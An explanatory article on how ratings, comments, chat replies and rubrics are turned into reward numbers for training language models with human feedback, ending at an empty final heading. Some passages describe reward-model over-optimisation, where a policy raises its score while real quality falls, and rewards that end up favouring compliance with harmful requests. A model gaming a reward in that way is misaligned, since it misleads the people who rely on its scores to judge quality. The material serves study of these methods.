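# Turning Qualitative Human Feedback into Training Signals, and the Bias It Can Carry

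## Why training needs a number, and what people give instead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts an AI model according to people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing. That first stage produces a model that can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

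People can easily see what is wrong with a reply like that, but the procedure for adjusting the model needs numbers, and people mostly offer a remark, a click, a choice between two answers or another question. Qualitative feedback, meaning any human judgement that does not arrive as a measured quantity, has to be turned into a number before it can train anything. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code and supply the number, but no program can check in the same way whether a message to a friend in trouble is kind. That number has to come from raters, the people whose judgements go into training, whether they are hired, surveyed or just using a chatbot.

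In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to train agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

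### How the update works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model can therefore be seen as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes the policy's parameters, its billions of adjustable values, to make some answers more likely and others less likely.

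Suppose the policy π, with parameters θ, writes answer y to prompt x. The answer gets a reward r, a number for how good it was. The simplest training rule then changes the parameters in proportion to

r(x, y) × ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of this particular answer fastest. The size of the reward determines how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of −1 makes the answer less likely. This rule, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and the algorithms now in use are mostly refinements of it.

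The formula also shows why training needs a number. The direction of the update comes entirely from the model and the answer it wrote. Human opinion enters only as the multiplier, so a comment like "it sounded a bit cold" has to be converted into a number first. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, says that feedback has to be "optimizable". Some methods use a comment to shift the probabilities of individual tokens without a separate score, but then the size of each shift is the number.

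Training needs a multiplier for every answer the policy writes, and the policy writes far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of human judgements and use it to predict the reward of new answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate. They then ranked the policy's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings trained the reward model. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm updated the policy according to that score.

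### What raters and users actually give

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the human judgement is easy to follow. The prompt asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. In message A, the writer expresses sympathy, acknowledges that this must be very hard, tells the friend that his worth doesn't depend on having a job, and offers to meet for coffee this week. In message B, which is breezier, the writer tells him that the company didn't deserve him, that everything happens for a reason, and that he shouldn't stress and will bounce back in no time. A rater commented that B plays down the friend's pain, dismisses his valid feelings, and lacks real empathy.

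The same opinion could have reached the developers in several other forms. The entries in the second column below are invented, apart from the comment.

| Form of feedback | With the two messages | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text comment | "B plays down his pain" | A specific fault, and the reason it is one | How much the fault matters |
| Rating | 4 out of 5 for A, 2 for B | A level for each answer | Which part of the answer earned it |
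| Choice between two answers | A over B | An order | The size of the difference, and whether either is any good |
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down on B | Approval or disapproval of one answer | The reason, and the standard of comparison |
| Follow-up message | "Less cheerful, he's really upset" | What the user still wanted | Whether the rest was fine |
| Silent act | The user copies A, or closes the window on B | Some sign of use or disuse | The motive |

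Ratings are already numbers, but Fernandes and colleagues point out that reducing a complex answer to one score is a hard and ill-defined task for a person, that the results vary a good deal, and that a score may not separate two answers of similar quality. Rankings tend to be easier to collect. Neither is as detailed as a comment, which can give reasons that developers can use to write scoring criteria or train graders. Developers also discard detail they have collected. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, and the team reduced this to a plain A or B before training the reward model.

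Follow-up messages take no extra work to collect, since users send them unprompted, and they can be very precise. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a yes followed by a needless restatement, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The reply identifies the extra words as the fault. It is less clear whether models learn from this detail in training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of such replies, and not only on whether they were positive or negative, helped on a benchmark of short questions written by people but not on one of longer and more complex questions.

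The main difficulty with silent acts is interpreting them, and researchers disagree about even the most common one, continuing the conversation. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat characters for a live product, lists a user's next message within ten minutes as a sign of satisfaction. By that rule, the complaint about water would count in the model's favour. *WildReward* (2026) is more selective. It treats a relevant follow-up question as implicit approval, sorts feedback into five levels of satisfaction, and allows for users who react badly when a model rightly refuses them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) is stricter still, recording silence, sarcasm or moving on without a word as no clear verdict. That seems the safest reading of any single exchange, but it discards any information the silence held and leaves users who never react as missing data.

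Some silent signals are nonetheless informative. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), readers tended to spend longer on whichever of two answers they liked, and gaze and mouse movement carried much more weight in predicting their preference than answer length did. But such signals have to be interpreted in context. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), which studies Google-style AI summaries above search results, identifies the behaviours that would distort the satisfaction estimate if misread and trains a model specifically to interpret them. Meta's team tried five signals: continuing, a "love" reaction, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. They ended up using only continuing and thumbs up, and only to help select training examples. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept annotators' choices between answers as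 the main source of reward.

### From choices to rewards: the Bradley–Terry model

The standard way of turning choices into rewards is older than computers that could write. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the combined strength:

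P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A reward model can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the reward. Substituting, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A), gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two comforting messages have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1.0, A wins about 73% of the time. That rises to about 88% for a gap of 2.0 and 95% for a gap of 3.0.

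In training, the reward model reads the prompt with each of the two answers and outputs a reward for each. It is usually a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Say the reward model currently gives message A 1.5 and message B 0.5. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. A vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, because the model gave that vote a lower probability. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these corrections balance and the gap stays at 1. A reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other. In practice, few pairs get a hundred votes and many get only one, so the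 reward model has to estimate the odds from what raters chose in similar cases.

So the gap measures how reliably people prefer A, not how much they prefer it. If nearly everyone found A slightly warmer, the gap would be large. If half the raters were appalled by B and the other half mildly preferred it, the gap would be zero. The votes also leave out the reason for the choice, so a vote against B looks the same whether the rater disliked the false cheer or the slang.

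Rankings are split into pairs, which go through the same formula. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. They kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training step because shuffling them with pairs from other prompts made the reward model overfit. *CharacterFlywheel* still uses Bradley–Terry reward models, built on a 70-billion-parameter language model.

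Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 predict the same choices as 101.5 and 100.5, or as −3 and −4, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a different arbitrary constant could also be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predictions. Message B's reward of 0.5 therefore does not mean that B is slightly good. Both messages might be excellent, or both dreadful, since, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative. Ouyang and colleagues chose the zero point by convention, shifting all rewards so that the answers their contractors had written averaged 0.

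### From rewards back to the policy

An arbitrary zero would be awkward if the raw reward went straight into the update. Were all rewards to come out positive, every answer the policy happened to write would get a push upwards, the bad ones included, and only over a very large number of samples would the better answers pull ahead. Developers avoid this by using the advantage, which is how much better an answer is than the policy's usual output. One common way to get it is to have the policy write a group of G answers to the same prompt, score them all, and subtract the group's mean:

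advantage of answer i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Four comforting messages written for the same prompt might get rewards of 1.5 (message A), 0.5 (message B), 1.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean of 1.0 gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, +0.2 and −0.2. The update makes message B less likely, even though its reward was positive. If the reward model adds the same offset to every answer to this prompt, the mean rises by that amount and the offset cancels. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. This puts prompts on a common scale but inflates small differences when a group's rewards are nearly equal, and some researchers leave that step out.

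In this set-up, the whole answer gets a single advantage. Message B opens with a blunt but sympathetic line about how much losing the job must hurt, and the update lowers the probability of that line as strongly as it does the remark about everything happening for a reason. The rater distinguished between the two in the comment, but the number doesn't record that distinction.

The reward model is also only an estimate of what raters would say. Over-optimisation is training a policy so hard against this imperfect estimate that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of summarising policies against one reward model, from lightly to very heavily, and had people compare the results with summaries written by humans. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less than the reward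 model predicted, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences. In chatbots, the symptoms have included stock openings such as "Certainly!", needless apologies, and long, confident answers that help no more than short ones.

The usual way to limit over-optimisation is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those it had before this stage, which keeps its answers close to the kind that raters have judged. A heavier penalty limits the problem more but slows training. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward itself comes from a learned model.

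## Reading a score directly out of a rating or comment

The most direct way to turn a judgement into a reward is to map it to a number without first breaking it down into written criteria. A four-star rating becomes 4, and an annoyed remark might become −0.6. A rating is already a number, though it carries less information than it seems to.

### Ratings

A rating scale is ordinal, meaning it only puts answers in order. A 4 ranks above a 3 and a 3 above a 2, but the two steps need not be the same size, whereas the steps on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, are equal. Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that a user may move easily from 3 to 4 but keep 5 for something exceptional. The numerals only mark the order, so 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would work just as well as 1 to 5.

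An average, however, depends on the labels. Suppose a rater gives one model's two answers a 5 and a 2, and another model's two answers a 4 each. The second model wins by 4 to 3.5. With the alternative labels, the first wins by 21.5 to 16. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes the more general point that averaging ratings can reverse a rater's true preference between two systems. Researchers still average ratings. In a sample of 94 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps.

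Raters also differ in how generous they are. In this invented example, a strict and a lenient rater each score three of four comforting messages.

| Message | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Raw average | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | 3.0 | +1.22 |
| B | – | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | +0.61 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | −1.22 |

The strict rater puts A above C, and the lenient rater puts C above B, so their rankings together imply the order A, C, B, D. The raw averages put B first and A third, only because B went to the lenient rater. Training the raters doesn't remove such differences. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional raters used the same scheme for marking translation errors and had similar workloads, but their overall scores still varied by up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German, and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

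One remedy is to compare only answers scored by the same rater and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the resulting pairs. The rater's severity then cancels out because it affects both scores. But as with any choice between two answers, the pair doesn't record whether both are bad.

Another option is to standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's own mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. *ELQA* (2022), which evaluated answers to questions about English, did this to remove differences in generosity. Standardising restores the right order in the table, but it assumes that every rater received an equally good batch of messages. If the "strict" rater got worse messages, it erases a real difference. It also treats the steps on the scale as equal.

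Ordinal models drop that assumption. They suppose that the rater has a continuous impression of quality and gives a higher rating each time that impression passes a cut-point. Syiem and Velloso give an example in which the impressions follow a standard normal curve. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cut-point is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, with 25% of the curve below it. In practice, the model estimates the distances between cut-points from the data, together with the quality of the answers.

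The many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes for ranking AI models from such scores, adds a term for the rater:

ln [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the ability of the AI model that wrote the answer, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the severity of the rater, and τ_k the threshold for score k. A severe rater lowers the odds of every higher score, and the statistical model adjusts for this before producing any ranking. *Rating the Raters* (2026) stresses that all these quantities lie on one scale, so a rater's severity can be compared directly with the differences between the items rated. The raters have to score some of the same messages, though. Without messages C and D in common, we couldn't tell a strict rater from one who was given worse messages.

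Reward models can learn cut-points too. Many datasets record how strongly a rater preferred one answer, from "slightly better" to "significantly better", and developers have often put these levels into the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried demanding an extra reward gap of 3 for the strongest preference and none for the weakest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, have the model learn where each level begins. If s is the reward gap between the two answers and ζ_k the cut-point at which level k in favour of the first answer starts, then

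P(level k) = sigmoid(ζ_(k+1) − s) − sigmoid(ζ_k − s)

On a standard test, a model trained this way misranked 282 pairs, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. The average reward gap on misranked pairs was 0.5 rather than 3.8, though some of that difference may reflect the scale of the rewards, since the method penalises large cut-points and so tends to compress them. The advantage over hand-set levels was less consistent, and the best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons.

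Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted the labels by one level, as if the raters had misjudged the scale. Accuracy hardly changed even when every label was shifted, because the cut-points moved too. This helps when the whole pool of raters is generous, but it wouldn't correct for one generous rater among strict ones, since all of them share the same cut-points.

### Scoring the sentiment of a remark

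A comment usually has a tone that software can score, but it is harder to tell what the tone is about. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in a small game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing their values. A teacher could see the values and sent the learner chat messages after each round. An object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many. The study had 104 pairs play ten rounds each.

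The researchers then wrote a program to take the learner's place. It handles a remark in three steps:

1. It scores the sentiment with a word-based tool designed for social media, on a scale stretched to run from −30 to 30. "Keep it up excellent" gets +17.
2. It works out the target. Praise or criticism of the learner's play refers to the objects just collected. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner. "The light-blue squares are high valued" names its target outright.
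3. It uses a regression to find the values that best explain the sentiment.

The regression is

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²)

where ζ is the sentiment, f lists the share of each kind of object in the target, and w lists the values that the program is trying to discover. In words, the sentiment should equal the average value of the objects that the remark is about, give or take some noise. The program starts by guessing 0 for every value, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and revises its guesses after each remark.

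With the settings used in the study, the remark about light-blue squares, which scores +13, moves their estimated value from 0 to about 12.7. Suppose the learner had collected one blue square and one pink circle, and the teacher wrote "Keep it up excellent". Because the praise applies to both objects, both estimates rise to about 16.3, even if the circle lost points. Only later remarks can separate the two estimates. A single reward for a whole chatbot answer similarly fails to distinguish the good parts from the bad.

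Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new participants to teach three versions of the artificial learner. The basic program averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a small neural network trained on the earlier games averaged 35.0%. Human learners had scored 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their score after each round.

The third version, which reached 42.8%, used the same sentiment tool as the basic program but added two assumptions about how people talk. A teacher who just says "pink circles" is probably recommending them, and a feature the teacher never mentions probably matters little. Teachers therefore left much of the information unsaid, and a sentiment score alone misses it. But the game had only nine kinds of object, and the researchers could list the words people use for pink, whereas nobody has a comparable list for everything that might be wrong with a message to a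 friend.

### Letting a language model find the target

A language model can interpret comments without the word lists. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, object to a single sentiment score because it can't represent a remark like "the start is good, but the end is bad." Their method gives a language model the remark, the path the agent took, and the positions of nearby landmarks. The model first decides whether the remark evaluates what happened or suggests something else. It then lists the states (here, grid positions) that the remark refers to and labels each one good (1) or bad (0). Those labels are used to train the reward model.

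In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a 5-by-10 grid along a path that only the human evaluators could see. Household objects served as landmarks, so "Go above the clock" became a positive label for the square above the clock. The reward model kept a probability for each square, starting at 0.5. One positive label raised it to 0.75, and one negative label lowered it to 0.25.

The 26 participants, mostly university students, gave four rounds of feedback in each trial. Some wrote free comments, with or without instructions on what the agent could understand. Others chose between two paths or gave only a verdict on the whole path, such as "amazing". The researchers also simulated agents that received the true rewards.

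| Feedback | Trials ending in a perfect path |
|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Choice between two paths | 0% |
| Sentiment about the whole path | 0% |
| True reward for each square | 25.0% |
| True reward for the whole path | 0% |

After one round, instructed comments reduced the agent's errors by 42%, more than the true reward for each square did. A comment can refer to a square the agent has never visited, while the true reward covers only squares on its path. Only about 70.6% of the labels from comments were correct, though this was higher than the 63.7% for labels derived from choices between paths.

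The advantage depended on the instructions, which told people to describe places and not to mention the target or earlier attempts. Without them, the difference between comments and choices was small and well within chance (p = 0.55). One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which didn't help the language model because it could see neither the path nor the star. Ordinary chatbot users get no such instructions. The sentiment baseline might also have been stronger if its participants had given more than an overall verdict. Their results show how much leaving out locations hurt performance, but not how well a sentiment tool would have done on the richer comments.

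The method also trained a simulated robot arm and a program that turns a Rubik's cube, and in both tasks it learned faster from ten comments than from ten choices. All three tasks have a known goal, so the researchers could check the result. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues leave chatbot answers, which have no true path to compare with the labels, to future work. Agreement between language models may partly substitute for that comparison. On the grid, 84% of the labels that five different models all produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one model produced.

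### Replies in real conversations

Replies to chatbots are much more plentiful than comments collected in experiments, but few clearly evaluate the previous answer. *WildReward* sampled 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, and used a language model to classify them. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

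To get rewards from such material, they sorted replies into the five levels of satisfaction mentioned earlier, treating anything doubtful as neutral. They recovered about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had approved of a closely related answer within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 answers on four levels, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. An ordinal model then learned the probability that an answer's level y exceeds each boundary, and the reward is

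R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This is the expected level, so the final step does treat the levels as equally spaced.

The larger of the two reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test that pits correct answers against more attractively presented wrong ones, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for a conventional one. Training Llama 3.1 8B with this reward model raised Llama's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6 when Llama generated new answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when the answers were collected beforehand.

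The refusals show how sensitive this approach is to misread replies. In an experiment with the smaller model, leaving out the 572 corrections, about 0.3% of the data, cut its accuracy at preferring justified refusals from 90.4% to 28.5%. The correction works in only one direction. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error in another collection of chats, where users praised models for complying with harmful requests. Scoring that praise as positive rewards behaviour that safety training is meant to remove.

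Liu and colleagues are more doubtful about learning from replies at all. When they trained the model Vicuna on this second collection, towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised, its score on short questions didn't change and its score on harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another model improved on the short questions. The amount of feedback is also disputed. Their annotators found feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations, because they counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification. That definition probably explains much of the disagreement with the 82% figure.

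Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is at fault. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

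That is a serious objection to evaluations that rely on such judges, but it isn't conclusive. Another language model decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. The experiment also tested whether feedback helps revise an answer, and did not train any model on that feedback.

A further test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives some idea of what a bare score loses. They deliberately damaged good answers and varied how much the feedback revealed. Feedback that explained the correction raised the share of repaired answers by 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Feedback that only indicated an error, which is roughly what a negative score conveys, raised it about a third as much, by 3 and 10 points.

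A user's reply, even when read correctly, may not reflect the answer's general quality. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback in the real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who gets a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed something about their diet. Scoring that reply as a complaint would penalize a good recipe.

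### The comment on the comforting message

The rater complains that message B plays down the friend's pain. Sentiment scoring might turn that comment into a single number, −0.6, which has the right sign but leaves out the reasons. The regression from the game could keep the reasons, but only if someone first listed the features of comforting messages, such as acknowledging or minimising feelings, and that list would already be a set of criteria. A language model could label B's sentences, giving 0 to "everything happens for a reason" and to the promise that he'll bounce back. The comment doesn't mention the sympathetic opening line, so the model's label for that line would be a guess.

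All three conversions assume that the negative tone is about the message. That is true here, but the other two remarks below, both invented, sound just as negative.

| Remark | What the tone is about | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Plays down his pain" | The answer | Negative |
| "God, this is so sad. Sending it now" | The friend's situation | Positive |
| "Worst day ever. Can you make it shorter?" | The user's own day | Mostly fine, but too long |

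A tool that counts gloomy words could mark all three as negative. A good language model would probably tell them apart, because each contains a clue about what it refers to. "This is awful" could refer to the draft, the lost job or the user's day, and nothing in the wording shows which.

Some of these mistakes do little damage. If sad topics attract sad replies, the reward model may give lower rewards to every message about losing a job, but the advantage calculation cancels this by subtracting the average reward for the prompt. The subtraction doesn't help when the message itself changes the user's mood. A message that takes the job loss seriously might get the reply "now I'm crying", while a breezy one gets "haha, true". A system that scores the tone of those replies will prefer the breezy message, even though the user cried because the other message took the loss seriously.

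## Rubrics, and graders trained on human reasons

A comment like "plays down his pain" names a fault that other messages could share, so a developer can turn it into a question to ask of any comforting message. A rubric is a list of such criteria, usually weighted, that add up to a score. To apply one, developers normally use a grader, a language model that reads an answer and writes a judgement, a score or both. For each criterion k, the grader records v_k = 1 if answer y to prompt x meets it and 0 if not. With w_k as the weight of the criterion, the score is

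score(x, y) = w_1 v_1(x, y) + w_2 v_2(x, y) + … + w_K v_K(x, y)

An invented rubric for the two messages about the lost job might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the loss | +5 | Yes: 5 | Yes: 5 |
| Offers help | +3 | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| Plays down the pain | −4 | No: 0 | Yes: −4 |
| Total (best possible: 8) | | 8 | 1 |

B earns its 5 points for its blunt but sympathetic opening line. A grader could instead find that line too offhand to count and accept the pep talk as a kind of help, in which case B would get 0 + 3 − 4 = −1. Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer than "how good is this message?", but they still need interpreting.

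A rubric has a fixed maximum score, so it can show that two answers are both poor, which a choice between them can't. Developers can also see where an answer lost points. But the policy is trained only on the total score, so the update still can't single out the line that earned answer B its points.

### Criteria written by the public

A rubric written entirely by developers contains their reasons, not the raters'. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public instead, as part of OpenAI's consultation on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 artificial prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.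 Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only one person's rating.

Language models then removed entries that weren't criteria, such as "+1" and "I like this", and contradictory ones, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

The full version of the dataset keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. Each one that an answer meets contributes

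mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the sum is divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root favours widely rated criteria, but only slightly. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one participant writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10. A single enthusiast can therefore count for nearly as much as 16 people with a moderate preference.

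The core version is much shorter. A language model rewords every criterion so that meeting it counts in the answer's favour, then merges duplicates. The process, which includes human review, then selects up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria and weights them equally.

Merging can remove disagreement as well as clutter. In one prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional to lead wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full rubric, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The core rubric omits both, so the dispute over tone is lost. It has four criteria, all of which a single answer can satisfy: a warning about the legal risks, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women in leadership, and no encouragement of men-only adverts.

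To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including 297 newcomers, rank three answers to prompts from a set of 140. One was the answer the first group had liked best. A language model rewrote that answer to produce the other two, one meant to meet more of the criteria and one meant simply to be clearer and more helpful. Individual raters preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed better with the raters' average ranking, matching it on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the core.

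These two results are compatible. If two-thirds of raters prefer an answer, a score that always sides with the majority will match the average ranking every time but only two-thirds of the individual votes. Larger gaps between scores also predicted people's choices more reliably.

Four criteria predicted rankings as well as 15, which is encouraging, but one of the three answers had been written to fit the rubric. On the four original answers, agreement with the average ranking was only 61% for the full version and 58% for the core, even though participants had just read those answers when they wrote and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers are hard to compare, but the lower figures may be a better guide to answers not written to fit the rubric.

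### Training on rubric scores

Hitzig and colleagues present their scores mainly as a diagnostic tool, and warn that training on them could encourage wordy, checklist-style answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did use rubrics for training, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question based on a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the grades were used to update Qwen with GRPO.

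They tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. The first divided the weighted sum of the criterion scores by the total weight. The second gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for an overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked better but makes it harder to see where an answer lost points. On HealthBench, a test in which physicians wrote the scoring criteria, a policy trained with the second method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings made without a rubric.

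Some of that gain came from the reference answers. A smaller experiment separated the two.

| What the grader used | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. In other studies, human rubrics were clearly better. In *RubricBench* (2026), graders using human rubrics picked the better of two answers about 85% of the time, well above their accuracy with rubrics they had written themselves. The difference was largest on safety questions, where human rubrics raised accuracy from 25–30% to over 90% because they spelled out when a model should refuse. *Rubricon* (2026)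 describes a method that refines its rubrics automatically. It did best of the methods compared, but its average correlation with human rubrics was only 0.43. The reference answers probably explain much of the contrast, since they supplied knowledge that a model writing a rubric from scratch would lack.

Even with human rubrics, the graders in *RubricBench* chose wrongly about 15% of the time. They sometimes misapplied a correct criterion, and some of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in what people prefer.

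### Who sets the weights

In CoVal's full version, the weights come from the public's ratings. For the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion and gave each label a weight by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The labels made little difference, and the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than the weights. The policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with all the criteria and labels, 38.8% without the labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

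Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, found larger effects. They point out that with equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong can outscore a correct one by adding a heading and a friendly closing. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once does not reliably fix this, and it slightly lowered accuracy on two of their six tests. Instead, they ask a model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders. If the answer changes with the order, they treat the two criteria as equal.

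Suppose the model ranks avoiding minimisation above acknowledging the loss, and both above offering help. If the more important criterion in each pair should count twice as much, the comparisons give this matrix:

| | Avoids playing down the pain | Acknowledges the loss | Offers help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids playing down the pain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Acknowledges the loss | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Offers help | ½ | ½ | 1 |

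No set of weights fits every entry. If the first criterion counts twice as much as the second, and the second twice as much as the third, then the first should count four times as much as the third, but the matrix has only 2. The method finds a compromise, the principal eigenvector. This is the list of weights w that the matrix M merely rescales when it multiplies them:

M w = λ w

where λ is the largest number for which this works. Here the weights come out at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by going round in a circle, the method asks the model to compare all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

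The new weights improved accuracy at identifying the preferred answer by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights across the six tests. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 16.7% to 19.1% after training with equal weights and to 23.5% with the new ones. Yang and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each accuracy test, which probably inflates those accuracy gains, but the new weights also did better in training. Weights may matter more when a rubric contains trivial or overlapping criteria.

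In this method, a model sets the weights without input from people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead fits the weights so that the weighted scores predict rankings of answers. Those rankings could come from people, but in the experiments the model being trained supplied both the rankings and the scores on each criterion. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does use human choices to train a model that writes criteria and weights, rewarding it when the resulting scores put the report people preferred above the one they rejected. But the reasons in such a rubric are still the model's guess at why people chose as they did.

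### What a list of criteria misses

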